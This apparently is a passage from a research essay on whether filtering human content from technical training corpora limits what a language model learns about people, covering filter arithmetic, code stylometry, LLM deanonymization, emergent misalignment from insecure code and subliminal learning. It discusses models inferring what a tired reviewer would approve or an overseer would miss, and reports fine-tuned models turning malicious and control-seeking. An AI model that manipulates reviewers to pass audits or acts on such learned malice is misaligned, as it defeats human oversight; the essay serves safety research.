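Suppose a corpus has a trillion tokens, and a tenth of them, 100 billion, are about people. A filter with 95% recall catches 95 billion and leaves 5 billion. If its precision is 80%, those 95 billion are four-fifths of everything it flags, so it flags 118.75 billion in total, of which about 24 billion are technical tokens. In general, with H tokens about people, recall R and precision P:

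human text left = H × (1 − R)

technical text lost = H × R × (1 − P) / P

| Recall | Precision | Human text left | Technical text lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 5 billion | 24 billion |
| 95% | 50% | 5 billion | 95 billion |
| 99% | 50% | 1 billion | 99 billion |
| 99% | 30% | 1 billion | 231 billion |

The filter in the first row loses under 3% of the technical text, which most developers would accept. The result in the second row is closer to that of document filtering, since half of the text Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged was harmless. In the last row, the filter loses more than a quarter of the technical text to remove another 4 billion tokens about people.

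The remaining 5 billion tokens are only about 0.6% of the filtered corpus, but that is still a lot of text. Rathi and Radford used slightly less, 4.8 billion tokens, to train each of the small language models in an early version of their classifier.

The text about people that a filter misses is also unlikely to be representative. Suppose a dataset has 100 billion tokens about people. 80 billion are names, licence headers and similar text, and the filter catches 99% of them. The other 20 billion are motives, excuses and attempts to persuade, and it catches 79% of those. A developer who checked only overall recall would see 95% and miss that 4.2 billion of the 5 billion remaining tokens are of the second kind, which matters far more for manipulation and audits.

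Precision also depends on how common the unwanted text is. The filter in the first row wrongly flags about 2.6% of technical tokens. If the same filter ran on a trillion tokens of which only 1% were about people, it would catch 9.5 billion of those and wrongly flag about 26 billion technical ones, so its precision would fall from 80% to 27%. Mathematics and well-kept libraries, where such text is rarer, would therefore lose more technical text for each human token removed than an issue tracker would.

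### From medicine to people

Medical words like "catheter" and "leishmaniasis" rarely appear in text about other subjects. Words about human life are much less reliable signals, especially in computing, where a parent process may kill its orphaned children. A keyword list would flag that sentence but miss an instruction to wait for the green light before unplugging a drive, which only implies an impatient reader. Rathi and Radford's classifier, which reads the text on both sides of each word, should prevent most false flags like the first, but it doesn't solve the problem of the missed instruction, which contains no words about people.

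Rathi and Radford also had to decide what counted as medicine. They put psychology, psychiatry and health policy outside the forget domain. These are the parts of medicine most concerned with how people think and how institutions behave, so excluding them avoided the hardest cases for a filter aimed at human content. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they avoided the boundary question by using an existing set of exam questions as their target, but no comparable exam defines what counts as human content.

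Someone would have to find out first whether human judges can agree. Raw agreement is misleading here. Suppose two people label the same text, each marks 10% of the tokens as human content, and they agree on 90% of all tokens. By chance alone they would agree on 0.1² + 0.9², or 82%. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, gives

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. (The language model that judged quality for Reflection AI reached 0.82 against its hand-marked pages.) With a kappa of 0.44, the precision of a filter would depend heavily on whose labels the developer used to measure it. Two reasonable people could easily disagree about whether the 5,000 limit in the invoice function is human content.

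Token filtering should keep its advantage over document filtering in technical text, and the advantage may well be greater there. Names, excuses and deadlines tend to come in short fragments surrounded by useful material, so a document filter would have to discard a large part of any repository to remove them. Classifiers that need little compute should also work for human content that looks much the same everywhere, such as author lists, licence headers and acknowledgements, as StarCoder's detector did for names.

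The finding that filtering does little damage to other abilities is less likely to carry over to human content. In these experiments, the damage appeared in subjects that overlap with the forget domain. Rathi and Radford found it in biology, and Chen and colleagues found it in chemistry and biology when they filtered too aggressively. Few subjects overlap closely with medicine, but every technical subject overlaps with human content, so filtering it could do a little damage in all of them that would be hard to see on any one test.

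O'Brien and colleagues give another reason for doubt. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but works poorly for general tendencies that a model can pick up almost anywhere. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, for example, their models were sometimes easier to provoke than unfiltered ones. Facts about a particular company are precise knowledge. A general sense of what makes a reviewer approve a change is much more like a tendency, because nearly every reviewed change contains a little evidence about it.

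The results of Tice and colleagues complicate this distinction. Their filter changed a tendency, the share of harmful choices, by 14 percentage points. But adding about 1% artificial text in which AI systems behave well, without any filtering, produced a much larger change, and that model chose the harmful action only 9% of the time. Adding good examples seems to have improved behaviour more than removing bad ones, but it wouldn't help anyone who wants a model that knows little about people.

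The result I would trust least outside medicine is that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few samples the filter misses. The risk is greater when the filtered subject is people, since a larger model may also infer human content from code that passes any filter.

One of their side results bears on Garrabrant's hope of an alarm that detects reasoning about people. They trained a simple classifier on the internal states of their filtered models, and it could tell medical tokens from others almost as well as it could with an unfiltered model. It was much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. If human content behaves the same way, overseers of a filtered model could probably detect that it is processing something about a manager, but would have more trouble telling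 whether it is working out what the manager may approve or what the manager would miss.

A narrower forget domain would reduce most of these problems. A developer could target only the text in which reviewers explain what persuaded them or authors discuss how to get past a referee, rather than everything about people. Judges would probably agree on more of the labels, and the filter would affect less of the code. It would also leave most human content in the corpus, so it would mainly serve the argument about audits.

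## What a model can still learn about people from technical text

A filter can remove a name or a complaint by finding the words, but this doesn't work for what Kumar and Garrabrant call implicit human models, where the information lies in how somebody wrote a program or why they wrote it at all. Several research groups have measured how much of this information a model can recover, mostly for privacy or security reasons.

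### Recognising programmers by their style

Coding style is probably the best-measured implicit trace. In *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015) trained a classifier on C++ programs from Google Code Jam, a contest in which many people solve the same problems. They used about eight files from each programmer, averaging 70 lines, and tested the classifier on other files by the same people. It identified the right programmer 98% of the time among 250 programmers and about 94% among 1,600, where guessing would succeed less than once in a thousand tries.

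The classifier used the words in the code, its layout and its syntax tree, which is a diagram of how the parts of a program fit inside one another. In the invoice function, for example, the tree has an `if` that contains a comparison and a `return`. Another programmer might have combined both checks in one long condition, which would give the tree a different shape. Deleting comments or changing the indentation doesn't alter the tree.

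One set of measurements, which counted how often each kind of node is directly connected to each other kind, usually did about as well alone as all the measurements together. This probably doesn't show that style survives without names, because most of the pairs counted must have included words or symbols from the programs themselves. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues counted about 45,000 pairs, but the 58 types of node can form at most 58², or 3,364, pairs of types.

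There is better evidence that style survives renaming. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues say that accuracy stayed high on code from commercial obfuscators, tools that make programs hard to read. In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*, Caliskan (2015) went on to identify authors from compiled programs, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Compiling a program discards its comments and layout, and usually most of its names. The paper still concludes that programmers who want to stay anonymous "need to take extreme countermeasures".

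Language models have recognisable styles too. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, had 20 models write 50,000 programs, and their best classifier identified the right model 88.5% of the time. They report that it still worked after they deleted the comments and mangled the code. So when a developer replaces human code with a model's rewrite, the new code has that model's style.

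### Where identification gets harder

Contest programs are unusually easy to attribute because each has one author, who is always among the classifier's candidates. Most code in a public repository comes from several people. According to *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code* (2022), methods for attributing fragments of jointly written code have lower success rates. In *Git Blame Who?* (2017), Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues tested short, incomplete fragments from 106 open-source programmers and identified the author of a single fragment about 73% of the time. When they pooled enough fragments from the same account, accuracy rose to 99%.

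Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, trained seven code models to recognise 463 developers across six collections. On the five collections that each used a single programming language, the models were right 96% of the time on average. The sixth came from LeetCode, a site where people practise short programming problems. It had 198 authors and several languages, and the best model reached only 74%. Its accuracy depended heavily on how much code it saw:

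| Length of the LeetCode program | Correct author |
|---|---|
| 50 tokens or fewer | 50% |
| 51–100 | 63% |
| 101–200 | 73% |
| 201–500 | 76% |
| 501–1,000 | 82% |

Dipongkor and colleagues attribute many of the errors to a lack of variety in the code. One problem asks whether a number is a power of two, and most C++ programmers solve it with the same fast method, so their answers look alike. They also cite the models' averages of 64% on C++ and 94% on C# as evidence. But the collection had 142 C++ authors and only four C# authors, so a model that recognised C# had far fewer people to choose from, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

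Dipongkor and colleagues tested how well programmers could disguise their authorship by having GPT-4o rewrite programs in 28 ways and checking on LeetCode that each still worked. Removing comments, deleting unused code, and changing the order of a program's decisions were among the most effective disguises. The researchers attribute this to how much of the text these edits change. Comments therefore carry some of a programmer's style, though classifiers can do well without them.

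Before the experiment, other researchers had trained two of the models to treat programs as equivalent if they differed only in names, the order of statements or unused code. Such disguises fooled these two models less often than they fooled the models they were based on, apparently because the extra training had made them rely on structure. Arbitrary names in a training corpus might have a similar side effect. With nothing to learn from the names, a model would get more practice at reading the structure, where implicit traces remain.

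The results show that files contain a lot of information about who wrote them, even after heavy editing, and next-token training rewards a model for using it. They don't show that a classifier understands programmers, since it can separate programmer 17 from programmer 18 without any concept of what a programmer is.

Code seems to differ with a programmer's ability as well as their habits, so it may reveal more than who wrote it. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that skilled programmers were easier to recognise than less skilled ones, and that harder problems produced more distinctive code. If a model learned to estimate a programmer's ability, that could help it predict which mistakes the programmer is likely to make or miss.

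### Linking forum accounts to people

Technical discussion reveals much more about people than code does. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. All of the users had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who they were. The researchers removed names, links and usernames, then gave a language model with web access a summary of what each person had posted. The model correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of its identifications were correct.

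In a separate test, Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News accounts to a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles. With the threshold set so that 99% of the proposed matches were correct, they found 45.1% of the true matches. An older method, adapted from research on film ratings, found 0.1%. They also looked at 33 interviews in which scientists had described their past research to an AI interviewer. Anthropic had partly redacted the transcripts before publishing them. The model identified nine of the scientists, although the researchers could check these matches only by hand.

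These figures overstate the risk to an ordinary user. Somebody who links an account to LinkedIn isn't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say their edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. On the harder task of linking the accounts of people who discussed films in different Reddit communities, they found only 2.8% of the true matches at the same 99% precision.

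Some of the evidence in these posts was explicit, since the Hacker News summaries still mentioned institutions, interests and career history. A stricter filter could remove many of these details. The model could also search the web, so the test measures what an investigator can learn from a text, which is more than a model would learn by training on it. Even so, the results show that replacing usernames with numbers, as the StarCoder project did with its GitHub conversations, leaves in most of the information that identifies a person.

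### Putting scattered hints together

A developer might remove every statement of a fact and still leave hints of it in thousands of documents. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can work out the missing fact from such hints. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, meaning they gave the finished models a further, much smaller round of training.

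In one of the five tasks, the training text called Paris "City 50337" and gave its distance and direction from known cities. One document might give its distance from Sydney as 16,900 kilometres, which puts it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from another city gives a second circle, which normally crosses the first at two points, and a third distance usually settles which point is right. No single document contains enough information to identify the city as Paris.

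The researchers made the task harder by using only cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and adding small errors to the distances. They trained ten copies of GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities. When asked what City 50337 was, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred to answer questions about food, which the training examples never mentioned. Asked to choose the local food from a list whose other items came from neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer a probability of 57%.

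Other tasks went less well. The models could usually state a simple rule such as "add 14" after training on its inputs and outputs, but they struggled with more complicated formulas. When each set of examples came from one of two unlabelled rules, they were poor at naming the pair, though better than chance. Treutlein and colleagues doubted that models of the time could make such inferences where it would matter for safety, because real training text is far messier and the facts are more complex. But those models are now old, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both.

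The task closest to learning about people involved coins. The models trained on individual flips of biased coins, and one test was whether they could tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues calculate that this takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence. The usual approximation gives nearly the same number:

n ≈ (1.28 × (√(0.7 × 0.3) + √(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1)² ≈ 121

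The models were poor at stating the bias. But those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave a higher probability to 80% than those trained on the 70% coin did. From this difference, the researchers could tell which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4.

A code reviewer who approves 80% of changes with tests attached and 70% of those without is like a pair of coins with different biases. No single review reveals the preference, so a filter would find nothing to cut, but the history of a busy project contains far more than the 122 reviews given by the formula. O'Brien and colleagues thought filtering would handle this sort of general tendency badly. Real reviews differ in many other ways at once, so a model would need many more than 122.

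Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training documents into a prompt instead of training on them. GPT-3.5 then did worse on every task and essentially failed to identify the cities, though they didn't let it reason step by step, which would probably have helped. Developers therefore can't safely test a filtered corpus by showing a model a sample and asking what it can infer about people. The model might infer nothing from the sample and still learn something about them from training on the whole corpus.

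### Code as evidence of intent

Code can also affect how a model behaves towards people. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues, published as *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which they fine-tuned chat models on answers containing insecure code. This invented function has a typical flaw:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
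```

The function pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, so a visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can make the database do something its owner never intended. After training on answers with flaws like this, the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a version of Qwen2.5-Coder.

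Betley and colleagues ran two controls, training on secure code and on insecure code presented as educational, and neither had this effect. The second control is more informative because it suggests that the flaws alone don't cause the change. The change seems to depend on what the flaws imply about whoever supplied them. A teacher can helpfully show a class an insecure function, but an assistant who slips the same function into somebody's program without a warning is careless or hostile.

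The sum over possible authors from the first section offers one way to explain this. Suppose a model has learned from its pretraining that there are three types of author, and that it starts out expecting the careful type. Each insecure answer changes the probability of each type according to

P(type | answer) ∝ P(type) × P(answer | type)

With invented numbers, the probabilities change like this:

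| Type of author | At the start | Chance of giving an insecure answer | After 3 insecure answers | After 10 insecure answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Careless | 9% | 50% | 60% | 2% |
| Malicious | 1% | 90% | 39% | 98% |

After ten insecure answers in a row, carelessness is no longer a good explanation, and a model that keeps writing as a malicious author will also give malicious answers on other subjects. If the user had asked for insecure code to show to a class, all three types of author would have supplied it. The third column would then have the same number in every row, so the probabilities would not change.

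This account fits the controls but isn't established. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that researchers still dispute why the effects of such narrow training spread so widely, and that the rival explanations are hard to compare because researchers have tested them on different data and models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, as its full title indicates, attributes the effect to the erosion of a model's earlier safety training. On that view, the model may lose a restraint rather than infer anything about an author, although this makes the educational control harder to explain.

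The type of flawed training data also seems to affect how a model misbehaves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites an earlier observation that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice mostly give harmful recommendations.

A filter for human content would probably keep the insecure function, which mentions users and names, as most business software does, but contains no opinion, motive or complaint. Removing insecure code would require a separate filter for security flaws, which are common in public repositories. Li and colleagues tested StarCoder's base version on programming tasks that invite known vulnerabilities, and 340 of its 855 valid answers, or 40%, contained the flaw in question. Most insecure code on GitHub presumably comes from haste or ignorance, so ordinary training on it gives a model more evidence of careless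 authors than of malicious ones.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported an even stranger effect in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. In the setup that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, researchers tell one language model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers enthusiastically that it is the cat. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller open model.

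The numbers came from a language model, and the student is a language model too. If the transfer depends on the two having similar internals, a human programmer's love of cats couldn't reach a model this way, because no programmer has internals like a model's. If human preferences could also pass through lists of numbers, no filter for a technical corpus would be good enough. The 2026 paper's title also makes a narrower claim, that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, which ordinary pretraining doesn't use. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that adjusts a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone.

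The effect is therefore weak evidence about human-written code, but it is more relevant to synthetic corpora. If a developer had a language model rewrite a repository to remove its human content and then trained a new model on the result, the first model would be the teacher, and reading the rewritten files might not reveal every trait it passed on.

### Evoking knowledge and creating it

The models in the experiments on hidden cities, insecure code and number lists had already learned about Paris, hackers and people who love cats from pretraining on huge amounts of ordinary text. The technical text led the models to use this knowledge rather than teaching it to them.

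A model that had learned the positions of Sydney and other cities, but had no training text about France, might still work out from a list of distances where the hidden city, City 50337, is on the map. It couldn't work out what people eat there, because the distances don't contain that information.

The same is true of insecure code. If the model's pretraining text had never described malice, the table above would have no third row. After ten insecure answers, the model would assign almost all probability to a careless author, and it would have no malicious character to adopt. It might learn that certain patterns of code occur together, but it wouldn't learn from this how to threaten somebody or invade their privacy.

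These experiments don't show that a model trained only on filtered technical text would work out human psychology for itself, but they are more worrying for a developer who filters imperfectly. If some knowledge of people gets through the filter, as it nearly always will, technical text with no visible human content can still lead the model to apply it. The same risk arises if the developer later fine-tunes the model on conversations or puts ordinary human text in its prompt.

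The authorship studies don't settle the question either. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used a classifier with no prior knowledge of people, so the differences it found must have been in the code. But the classifier was trained only to tell the authors apart, and every training file had an author label, which a language model usually lacks.

### What StarCoder learned from GitHub

StarCoder is better evidence that a model can learn about people from technical text alone, because BigCode trained it from scratch on material from GitHub. However, about a fifth of its training text was natural language, and the commits included their messages, so the tests show what a model learns from technical sources that keep most of their human content.

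StarCoder learned a good deal about how people talk to each other on GitHub. Li and colleagues gave it the start of an issue in which somebody complained of running out of memory while using a popular software library. The model wrote the reply of a second participant, who began with "Hi", said that the library was not at fault, and suggested checking what else was using the graphics card. The reply is technically sensible and politely declines responsibility, in a way that people who have reported bugs will recognise.

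Li and colleagues turned StarCoder into a technical assistant without further training by giving it a long prompt of sample dialogues between people and a helpful, polite assistant, which it continued in the same manner. They describe the result as "somewhat capable yet brittle", since its output sometimes included wrong solutions, false statements or offensive comments. The prompt accounts for part of the assistant's manner, because it described the assistant's character at the start and included examples of it asking what a user meant and declining to choose between a pizza and a burger. The model still had to interpret that description well enough to follow it.

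Another experiment suggests that StarCoder had learned something about programmers' intentions. Li and colleagues noticed that it sometimes answered a HumanEval problem with an empty function or a comment telling the reader to insert code there, as a teacher might write in an exercise for students. They then put a file name that suggested a folder of solutions before each problem, along with a comment saying that the correct implementation followed. The score rose from 33.6% to 40.8%.

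The added lines contain no information about how to solve the problems. They only make it more likely that the file's author meant to provide a working answer. The same idea didn't help every model. It made almost no difference to StarCoder's base version, and the comment alone lowered the score of CodeGen, another code model.

Li and colleagues also tested for social bias and general knowledge. StereoSet uses sentences such as "our housekeeper is ___" and compares how likely a model is to choose a stereotypical word or its opposite. A score of 50 means no preference. CrowS-Pairs is similar. The table compares StarCoder with CodeGen and with LLaMA, an early general model from Meta.

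| Test | StarCoder (15.5 billion parameters) | CodeGen (16 billion) | LLaMA (13 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, preference for stereotypes | 55.5 | 61.3 | 63.4 |
| StereoSet, preference for meaningful words | 86.2 | 87.3 | 87.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, preference for stereotypes | 61.9 | 59.1 | 67.8 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 34.2% | 27.8% | 46.9% |
| CoQA, questions about a passage | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

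A stereotype is a crude and often false part of a model of people. StarCoder tended to give stereotyped text a higher probability on both tests, so it had learned some stereotypes from GitHub, though fewer or weaker ones than LLaMA. Its CrowS-Pairs scores varied widely by subject. It scored 50.8 for gender, which is almost neutral, but 74.3 for religion and 81.7 for disability, where LLaMA scored the same.

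These tests can't distinguish a model that never learned a stereotype from one that learned it but gave it no weight, because both would score near 50. The second row of the table rules out the simplest explanation, that StarCoder was just bad at English. StarCoder chose a meaningful word over an irrelevant one nearly as often as the other two models did. But a model could learn which words fit a sentence without learning what people believe about housekeepers.

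The MMLU result is slightly more informative. StarCoder scored above the 25% expected from guessing, so it had some knowledge of the subjects, which include the humanities and social sciences, but much less than a general model of similar size. It came closer to LLaMA on CoQA, where the answer is in the passage. These results are roughly what one would expect if StarCoder had learned to read from documentation and issue threads without learning much about the world outside software. However, the overall MMLU score doesn't separate questions about people from questions about physics.

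None of the tests covers how reviewers judge a change, which is the knowledge that matters most to the audit argument. A useful test would be to show a model two descriptions of the same faulty change and ask which one would make a tired reviewer more likely to approve it.

The results also can't show which part of the corpus StarCoder learned about people from. It might have learned nearly everything from the fifth that was natural language, in which case removing issues, documentation and web pages would remove most of what it learned about people, or it might have learned some of it from the code. To find out, a developer would need to train one model on the full corpus and another from scratch on a filtered version, then test both with the same questions about people. The developer should also train each model further on a small amount of ordinary conversation and measure how quickly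 its answers improve. If the filtered model caught up after a few thousand examples, the filter would have delayed its learning about people rather than prevented it.
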